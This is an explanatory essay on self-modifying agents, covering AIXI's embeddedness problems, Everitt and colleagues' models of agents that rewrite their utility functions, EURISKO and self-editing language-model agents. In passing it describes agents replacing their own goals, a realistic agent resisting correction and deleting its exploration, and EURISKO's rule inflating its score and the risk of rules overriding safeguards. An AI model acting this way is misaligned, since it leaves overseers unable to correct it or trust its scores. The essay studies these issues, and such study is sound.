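### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with its world in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the decision rule in one line:

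aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers the programs that respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The length of a program in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight, so simple worlds start out more likely than complex ones. The sum excludes programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen. In the rest of the formula, AIXI plans backwards from its last cycle, m. It picks the best action for every possible history, averages over the observations and rewards that could have come before, picks the best action in the previous cycle, and so on back to the present.

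Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and each describes a possible world. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives the first world a probability of 80 percent and the second 20 percent. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the first world and nothing in the second, while going right gives nothing in the first and 6 in the second. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 1.2 for going right, so AIXI goes right. With more cycles remaining, AIXI could also use the result to tell which world it is in, and the rule counts the benefit of knowing that.

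AIXI has one set of beliefs and one quantity to maximise, so it is coherent by construction. Its ranking also covers anything that could affect its rewards, whereas AlphaZero's covers only what happens on the board. But coherence and a broad ranking don't guarantee success. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes two worlds in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. The worlds differ only in which action is the good one. No agent, however intelligent, can do well in both, because it can't find out which world it is in until it is too late to change the outcome.

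### The anvil problem

In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two machines. Each reads what the other writes, but each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI does its calculations on its private tape, so nothing that happens in any world it considers can alter them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. They also point out that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything that happens in the worlds it considers, so it never considers a world containing a computer that runs AIXI exactly.

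The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded from this that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in *Anvil Problem*, a short reference entry). Nothing in AIXI's reasoning would rule this out, because its decision rule takes a maximum at every future step, which amounts to assuming that AIXI will always go on to make the best choice available. The formula cannot express the possibility that AIXI would make terrible choices after a blow to its hardware. Like the rook move in Leela's plan, the later actions in AIXI's plan are the ones that would be best, not a forecast of what the machine will do.

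AIXI can come close to representing its own destruction. It can predict that a falling anvil will crush a certain robot, and it can notice that the robot's arms move whenever it acts. It can even assign some probability to its observations ending, because the mathematics allows the interaction to stop early. But it can't infer from the laws of physics that the robot contains the machinery that makes its decisions.

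An agent could learn to take good care of its body without knowing that the body is its own. Suppose we train AIXI with rewards to avoid harming itself. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that once the anvil has landed, it is too late to start punishing. A trainer could lower the reward as soon as AIXI begins to lift the anvil, but AIXI would remain just as confident that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories. This objection is right about AIXI's beliefs but less convincing about its behaviour. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after enough lessons it might well learn that damage to this robot goes with low reward. It would then protect the robot as a player protects a character in a game.

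AIXI could also learn about its vulnerability indirectly. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with the box containing its hardware, so that the robot sometimes moves left when AIXI has chosen right. A modified AIXI could recompute its choice at each past step, compare it with what the robot did, and learn from the mismatches that touching the box makes the controls unreliable. It would treat this as a law of the world, and would then have reason to expect that crushing the box would ruin the controls permanently. It would still never consider that the box produces its choices.

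Hutter suggests that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might only require an agent to have and use a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm, but he leaves open whether AIXI meets that standard. He does think that AIXI in a robot body would probably improve itself, since this would bring more reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that the standard mathematical framework for such agents cannot properly evaluate actions that improve or protect the agent. AIXI's formula already assumes that all its future choices will be perfect, so an upgrade that improved its thinking would add nothing to the expected reward it calculates. The book proposes that an agent learn a model of itself as it learns a model of its environment. It argues that this isn't circular, because an agent with limited experience and computing power will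 only learn approximate models of either.

### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to have it model its actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an extremely simple world, where each reward copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes certain of this pattern.

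The proof is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it may seem, because it lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program could compute the sequence the adversary needs. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI learns any world without randomness if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

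One of the more elaborate designs gives AIXI a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. It lets AIXI consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, partly because a program could approximate it more closely the longer it ran. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what recursive self-improvement would mean for it.

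Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, predicts its own behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a weighted list of policies it might be following and updates the weights according to how well each policy predicts its actions. It then picks the action that looks best if its later actions follow these predictions, whereas AIXI searches every possible sequence of actions to the end of its life. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares Self-AIXI to human planners, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

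Self-AIXI maximises expected reward and has the middle grade of reflectivity, self-prediction. It doesn't have privileged access, because it learns about itself from a record of its actions that an outsider could also study. Its performance is less certain than AIXI's. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the argument by having the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, and proves that this version eventually performs close to as well as possible.

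Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI can represent damage to itself, because one of the policies on its list might act sensibly until an anvil falls and erratically afterwards. But it treats its own policy as independent of how the world works, so studying physics would tell it little about its own circuits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. Its agents consider whole universes that include the agent, and predict their own actions together with everything else. What such an agent learns about the world can then be evidence about itself, and vice versa.

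Giving a coherent agent a self-model can change what it does without making it any more or less coherent. For example, an agent might play a game against an exact copy of itself in which each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed will defect, but one that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice can cooperate, because it expects the copy to do the same. Both agents are coherent, because both maximise expected reward.

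### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

None of these versions of AIXI can choose to change its own program, but the agents that Everitt and colleagues model can, because each action also selects their next policy or utility function. Each step gives an agent a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. An agent's total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

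What such an agent does depends on how it evaluates its own future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but takes into account that a new policy will choose its later actions if it switches to one.

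Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug in the program lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. For illustration, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average utility of 0.6 per step by playing well, but would earn 0.1 by moving carelessly. The command takes effect after the present move and carries no penalty.

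| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step after the change, which gives the maximum of 10. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing good chess whatever it types, so the command appears to make no difference. The realistic agent foresees that its successor will be satisfied with any move and will therefore play carelessly. It counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 × 1 for everything afterwards.

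The ignorant agent is dangerous because it is indifferent to changes to itself, and would choose one that wrecked its circuits as readily as one that did nothing. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents designed on the assumption that their actions can't affect them are typically ignorant in this sense, and AIXI fits that description. They add that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still evaluate its plans in the ignorant way, so a self-model offers no protection unless the agent's decision rule uses it.

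All three agents consistently maximise a well-defined quantity. The ignorant and realistic agents can share the same utility function and the same beliefs about the world. They differ only in whether they correctly predict who will be choosing later, so comparing them separates the effect of reflectivity from that of coherence. The hedonistic agent differs in its standard of evaluation. Everitt and colleagues note that it would replace its utility function even if it correctly predicted its later behaviour, since it would expect to be perfectly satisfied with the results.

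Accurate self-prediction also helps an agent stay coherent. Before it types the command, the ignorant agent ranks games by how well it plays. If it happens to type the command, its successor is indifferent between winning and losing. Each version may be consistent, but their choices together no longer follow one stable ranking of games.

### Why a realistic agent stays on course

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent avoids this. If its first policy is optimal, then at every later step its current policy will choose an action as good as the one the first policy would choose, judged by the original utility function.

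The proof starts with a policy that chooses optimally and could adopt a successor that would choose badly after some observation. In the model, the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so adopting this successor would yield lower expected utility than keeping the present policy. An optimal policy therefore never picks such a successor, which means the next policy is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

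Under the theorem, the agent may still modify itself. It may switch to faster code that makes the same choices, or adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas the theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy. They point out that Hibbard's result also holds for the ignorant agent, which might equally well follow a different optimal policy and damage itself.

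Everitt and colleagues also describe part of the result as nearly tautological, because a realistic agent is by definition one that correctly evaluates its modifications by its original goals. The result depends on the assumptions that the agent already knows exactly what each modification will do, that its utility function takes no account of modifications as such, and that changing itself has no side effects on what it observes. They suggest that future work should replace the assumed knowledge with an ability to learn what modifications do.

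Even a perfectly realistic agent may not do what its designers want. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what people value, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore at random, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. This problem affects the repaired version of Self-AIXI, whose proof depends on random exploration. If that agent could access its own code and evaluate changes realistically, it could have reason to delete the exploration that the proof requires.

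### How small errors can grow

The theorem also requires perfect optimisation, which no real agent achieves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if an agent only comes close. They consider an agent whose policy at the start is worth at most ε less than the best possible policy. In the worst case, they show, the expected loss of future value from step t onwards is

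min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ when valued at the first step. The agent can therefore accept a successor that will do great damage later, as long as the discounted damage is no more than ε. At that later step, the damage counts in full. The second term caps the loss, because an agent can't lose more than the maximum it could have earned.

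With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent to show that the worst case can come within a factor of γ of the bound. With these numbers, the agent earns 1 at each of the first 66 steps, adopting a new policy each time, and then earns nothing forever. The lost reward is worth less than 0.01 out of a possible 10 when valued from the first step, but the full 10 when valued from step 67. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99, the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

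These figures are averages over what the agent might observe, and a single run can go wrong much sooner. Suppose the first observation has a one in a thousand chance of being a red light. An agent with the same ε and γ could adopt a successor that earns nothing after a red light, because the expected loss is only 0.001 × 9. If the light is red, the agent loses all its utility from the second step onward.

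Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, its loss at any time is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.2. If the probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Both agents still choose the best action according to their own beliefs and utility function, and they never adopt a successor that would do worse by that standard. The bounds aren't exactly comparable, because 0.01 is an error in total value for imperfect optimisation and an error at each step for the other two. The flawed utility function has a larger bound than imperfect optimisation at the start, but a smaller one from step 30.

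The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves depends on how the fixed agent's error is limited. Tětek and colleagues get a constant bound for that agent by holding its error below ε at every step, not just at the start. Without this assumption, a fixed policy could also perform well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, since it can depend on how many steps have passed. The assumption makes sense if the agent has a reliable decision procedure that considers each situation afresh, because the agent will then decide as carefully at later steps as at the first. An agent that can modify itself may replace that procedure with a less careful one.

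The result depends on several further assumptions, which Tětek and colleagues list. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, and no person corrects it. It discounts the future exponentially, while the people judging it care about what happens later for its own sake. Someone who discounted the future as steeply as the agent does would lose at most ε. Most importantly, this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that near-perfect optimisation doesn't guarantee lasting good performance, but it doesn't show that a typical agent would decline this fast, or at all.

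The agent in this model also has no explicit knowledge that it makes mistakes. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that could reason about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. Such reasoning would be self-assessment, the highest grade of reflectivity. They warn that it might not help, because an agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

### Whisky and gold

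*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, presents the problem as a simple game. The agent has to cross a grid to reach a gold coin, with a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but also raises the agent's exploration rate, the setting that determines how often it acts at random, so most of its later moves are random. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask. Drinking is self-modification rather than ordinary learning because it changes a setting of the agent's own program.

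Some standard learning methods evaluate the whisky as the ignorant agent would. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action will follow, whether or not the agent takes it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explains that such a method assumes the best plan after drinking is still to go straight to the gold. The whisky then looks like extra reward with no downside. SARSA, a closely related method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Its estimates for the squares beyond the flask include the effects of the staggering, so it can learn that drinking is a bad idea.

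SARSA might thus learn the same behaviour as a realistic agent, but it has no self-model. It learns only that drinking the whisky tends to lead to lower reward, without representing its exploration rate or predicting that whisky will change it. That is enough when an agent can get drunk many times and start each new attempt sober. It would not help with an anvil, where the agent has to predict the damage without ever having experienced it.

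Language models are harder to test on this task because their training text describes the effects of whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) deals with this by calling the flask an "item" worth 5 points and not mentioning random actions. The model then has to learn from experience that the item affects its own behaviour.

Small changes to the game can remove the need for a self-model. In the version used in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one 90 percent of the time after it drinks whisky, but the agent's exploration setting stays the same. An agent could treat this as a fact about the world, that the controls stop working properly near whisky, just as the modified AIXI could treat tampering with its hardware. The agent's movements look much the same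 in either version. Whether drinking counts as self-modification depends on where the designer draws the line between the agent and its environment. Tětek and colleagues note that there may be no clear line for an agent that is physically part of its world.

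## Compilers and other program optimisers that can rewrite their own code

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An optimising compiler also makes the program faster or smaller, and many can process their own source code to produce a faster compiler. Such a compiler has no self-model and no obvious goals, so it is the clearest candidate for self-modification without reflectivity or coherence. It qualifies only if this counts as the compiler changing itself, rather than a person changing it by running it on its own source code. Some related programs search for the fastest possible code, which raises the question of whether optimising for a fixed measure such as running time amounts to coherence.

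### How a compiler compiles itself

Optimisation changes how a program works without changing its results. If the source code multiplies 60 by 60, the compiler can work out 3,600 in advance. If a calculation inside a loop gives the same answer every time, the compiler can move it outside the loop. It can also delete a calculation if nothing uses the answer. Many compilers also have a table of short instruction sequences with a better replacement for each. The compiler's developers chose all these rules beforehand.

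A self-hosting compiler can compile the source code it came from. Suppose its developers have written a new version with a better optimiser, which cuts the running time of most programs by a fifth. They build it in three steps:

1. The old compiler compiles the new source code, producing version 1. Version 1 contains the better optimiser, but its own machine code comes from the old one, so it runs slowly. Say it takes ten minutes to compile a large program.
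2. Version 1 compiles the same source code, producing version 2. The better optimiser has now processed the compiler itself, so version 2 does the same job in eight minutes. It gives the same output as version 1, because both carry out the same source code.
3. Version 2 compiles the source code again, producing version 3. Since versions 1 and 2 give the same output, version 3 should match version 2 exactly. If it doesn't, the developers know that something is wrong.

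Version 3 also takes eight minutes, as would any later version built from the same source. The compiler speeds up only once, because running faster doesn't make it better at optimising. Any further gain has to come from new source code.

In step 2, version 1 reads one file and writes another, as it would when compiling a calculator. The running copy of version 1 does not change. A developer picks the file and decides whether to install the result, so the developer is the one changing the compiler. The Mars rover that damaged its own computer didn't need understanding to count as self-modifying, so the compiler's lack of understanding isn't what disqualifies it.

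A compiler would become part of a self-modifying system if its developers wrote a script that recompiled it every night and installed the result. The compiler and script together would then replace their own machine code with nobody present. Such a system has no self-model and nothing like a ranking of outcomes, so it refutes the claim that self-modification logically requires the other two properties. But it can make only the change that its developers chose, and after the first night or two every new copy is identical to the last. It therefore provides very little evidence about what a capable system would do if it were free to rewrite itself.

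### Searching for the best program

Ordinary compilers rarely find the best possible machine code. A superoptimiser searches for it among programs that might do the same job. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the idea with a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, using a subset of the Motorola 68020 processor's instructions. It stops at the first sequence that behaves like the original. Massalin first checked candidates by logic, then switched to running them on test inputs and inspecting by hand the ones that passed. Testing raised the rate from about 40 candidates a second to 50,000, but a 12-instruction program still took several hours to find.

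One of the results computes the sign of a number: −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. A standard compiler used nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could do it in six. Massalin's program found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. It uses the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when a calculation carries or borrows past the highest digit. The first instruction doubles the number x, which moves its sign into the flag. The second turns the flag into a value d, which is −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled number, which sets the flag to 1 unless x was zero. The fourth adds d, d and the flag to give the sign.

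| x | d | Flag | d + d + flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, applied superoptimisation to a self-hosting compiler. A superoptimiser's discoveries can therefore speed up a compiler, but only if people add them to it.

Trying every sequence becomes hopeless as programs grow. STOKE, the system that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) present in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, makes random changes instead. It searches sequences of up to 50 instructions, without loops, for 64-bit x86 processors. At each step it replaces an instruction or part of one, or swaps two instructions, and then works out the cost of the result. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost as

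cost = ωₑ × error + ωₚ × running time

where the two weights, ωₑ and ωₚ, set the importance of correctness and speed. STOKE estimates the error by counting wrong bits in the output on a set of test inputs, 32 to begin with. It estimates the running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction. When a candidate passes every test, a theorem prover checks whether it matches the original on all inputs, given a simplifying assumption about how the code uses memory. If the prover finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests.

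For a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE produced code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the best code from the GNU compiler. STOKE used a single instruction for a large multiplication that the compiler had split into four smaller ones.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system built on AlphaZero that treats writing a sorting program as a game in which each move adds one instruction. The reward depends on whether the program sorts a set of test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is. For lists of three items, the test set can include every possible order.

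AlphaDev's programs sort three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program, and five items in 42 instead of 46. For four items, they match the human record of 28. One saving comes from a step that puts the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, first. An earlier step already ensures that B is no larger than C, so the program only has to compare A with B. A brute-force search through about 10³² programs confirmed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items.

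Mankowitz and colleagues adapted STOKE's random search to the same tasks, and it tried as many as 31 trillion programs, compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev. But when it started from a nearly optimal program, the random search matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length lists with less computing.

The AlphaDev team translated the system's sorting programs into C++ and submitted them for review, and the programs became part of a standard C++ library. Sorting five items became up to 70 percent faster, and sorting more than 250,000 items became about 1.7 percent faster. A later AlphaDev built with that library might run code that an earlier AlphaDev had discovered, but people would still have translated, reviewed and installed it. The question of who puts the change into effect also applies to optimisers built on language models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

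### Whether a cost measure amounts to coherence

Ranking programs by a single score rules out circular preferences, just as AlphaZero's single value does for chess moves. An ordinary compiler has no such score. It applies its rules one after another, and an early change can prevent a better one later. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of a function that cycles through three values, written with an obscure trick. The GNU compiler translates the trick literally, while STOKE finds a simpler program of five instructions. A compiler that always chose the fastest program would produce equally fast code however the programmer had written the function, so the GNU compiler fails a consistency check here, much as Leela did.

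STOKE's choices are less consistent during its search than at the end. While searching, it always accepts a change that lowers the cost, but it sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. With the settings that Schkufza and colleagues used, it accepts an increase of 10 about 37 percent of the time. It can therefore swap program A for program B and later swap back, and a tester who treated these steps as preferences would find many contradictions. At the end, STOKE takes the correct candidates with the lowest costs, measures how long each one takes to run, and returns the fastest.

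Even this is a very limited kind of coherence. The ranking covers only replacements for one piece of user-supplied code, and it involves no beliefs about uncertain outcomes. A program that picks the smallest number in a list is just as consistent. The case for calling AlphaDev coherent is stronger because, like AlphaZero, it predicts where its moves will lead.

Superoptimisers and AlphaDev are neither reflective nor self-modifying. If a narrow ranking is enough for coherence, they are coherent, like the chess and Go programs, and so have one of the three properties without the others. If coherence requires more, they have none of the three.

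### EURISKO, which edited its own rules

EURISKO modified itself. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored mathematics using rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme cases of an interesting concept. AM rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but the share of its ideas worth keeping then fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this decline to AM's inability to discover powerful new rules for the fields it opened up.

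EURISKO stored each rule in the same format as any other concept, with labelled slots for the rule's conditions, its actions and its worth, a score from 0 to 1,000 (Lenat, 1983). One rule could therefore copy, edit or delete another.

EURISKO became known for winning a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. It simulated battles and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into new design rules. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat checked the results every morning, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for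 New Microcircuit Structures* that EURISKO also designed some novel microchips.

Learning rules about ships is mostly ordinary learning, but EURISKO also changed its rules for making changes. In one run, it tried to generalise a successful rule by replacing an AND in the rule's conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never any more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept forbids replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions.

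EURISKO kept records of how well its rules worked, used those records to identify one of its own edits as a mistake, and made later edits differently. This is a narrow kind of self-assessment, so EURISKO had some reflectivity and isn't an example of self-modification without it.

EURISKO is a better case of self-modification without coherence, because its rules could interfere with their own ranking. One rule that it created soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, EURISKO didn't plan to cheat. Its edits happened to produce the rule, and its scoring system rewarded it. Because the rules could alter any of EURISKO's code, including safeguards, Lenat added a small protected layer that they couldn't change.

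One new rule called for deleting every rule that EURISKO had made, and luckily it was among the first deleted. Johnson describes other rules that did little except trigger themselves, trapping the program in an endless loop. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs".

EURISKO had mixed results when it modified its own code, which was in the programming language Lisp. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a more thorough one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in parts of its code. This occasionally helped but usually caused a bug, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

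Most of this evidence is Lenat's own account, which Johnson's article also draws on. It supports Omohundro's claim that safe changes need self-understanding. Lenat reports that EURISKO succeeded in rewriting code only when the code was in small labelled slots, each with a known purpose, format and typical running time. These labels gave EURISKO a partial model of its own code. At first, each rule consisted of blocks averaging about 60 lines, and editing them almost always made things worse. Lenat gradually divided the rules into more slots, and useful new rules began to appear as the average block shrank to three lines.

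STOKE's success suggests that a good test can sometimes replace understanding. STOKE changes code at random and still produces working programs, because it tests them and then tries to prove them correct. A system with an equally reliable check could safely speed up its own code without a self-model. But the check compares the new program's output with the old one's, so it can't help a system improve its decisions. EURISKO searched for better rules, but it could judge them only by a worth score that the rules themselves could inflate.

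## Language-model agents that edit their own code

EURISKO usually broke its own Lisp code because it swapped one function for another with no information about what the surrounding code was for. A language model can read a program, explain what each part does and write a working replacement. Since 2023, researchers have used this ability to build agents that edit the software they run on. These agents clearly modify themselves, but a model that can discuss its own source code also seems to have some reflectivity, so they may not be examples of self-modification without reflectivity.

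Most of these agents use the same loop. A language model proposes a change to its scaffold (the prompts and code around it). The system runs the changed agent on a benchmark, a set of tasks that a computer can mark, and keeps good versions to modify in the next round. The model's weights stay the same.

### Trial in place of proof

The loop is a practical substitute for the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs before each rewrite. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build such a machine before powerful language-model agents arrived. To prove that a rewrite will help, a Gödel machine has to start from an exact description of its own code and of how its environment responds to it, so it needs an accurate self-model before it can make its first change.

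Nobody knows how to supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a useful-sounding new tool for running tests. Its effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Their system tries the tool and measures the result. An agent that works this way doesn't have to know why a change helps, and it can even be wrong about what the change does.

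### What the agents can change

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an early version of the loop. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a rule for scoring it, asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take itself as input. Its own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on n tasks:

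û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u is the task's scoring rule and L is the language model. Each improver then produces the next one:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Only the improver changes. GPT-4, the tasks and the scoring rules stay fixed.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in certain hidden positions. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the improved improvers on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It scored 75 percent on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 21 percent for the original improver, but gained less than two points on another task. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score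 fell over the rounds, and only 12 percent of runs gained 3 percent or more.

The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies a whole coding agent. The first agent was a simple Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

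After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent. The agents learned techniques familiar to any programmer: viewing part of a file, replacing one passage without rewriting the rest, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

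The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for writing proposals, choosing parents and scoring agents remained fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats self-improvement as recursive if a change the system keeps affects how it makes the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this standard because the agent edits its own code, but it can't change how o1 produces proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that decides on changes, and it can edit either part. It still can't change the model, the evaluation or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

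Other successors change how the system proposes or selects edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents compare several runs before editing, whereas earlier systems used a single failure. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) replaces task scores in the selection step with agents' inspections of one another's code. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also uses no benchmarks during self-modification. Its agents may edit any file in their own repository, guided only by records of earlier self-modification attempts. After ten generations, one of them solved 55 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, up from 44 percent at the start.

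The loop also works outside coding. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that carries out tasks in rooms, practises at night and edits itself. The next day it completed 45.2 percent of tasks it had never seen, compared with 41.6 percent for an unchanged copy.

### Switching self-modification off

Self-modification may not be the cause of a rising score, because any competent programmer could have improved such simple starting agents. The best control is a run in which the original agent, itself unchanged, makes every edit to its descendants.

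| System and test | Starting agent | Original agent makes every edit | Agents edit themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14% | 28% | 38% |
| Hyperagents, predicting whether papers are accepted | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Hyperagents, designing rewards for a robot | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
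| SelfSearch with DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

Without self-modification, the Darwin Gödel Machine still achieved about 60 percent of its improvement. The hyperagents' result on papers looks much more dramatic, but part of the gain came from learning the answer format, since the starting agent scored zero for using the wrong one. In SelfSearch, the difference between runs with and without self-modification is two to four tasks out of 120, which could easily be chance. *Organon* (2026) reports seven runs in which all progress came after the agent first modified itself. This is weaker evidence than a control run, because the agents typically made their first modification after only four attempts.

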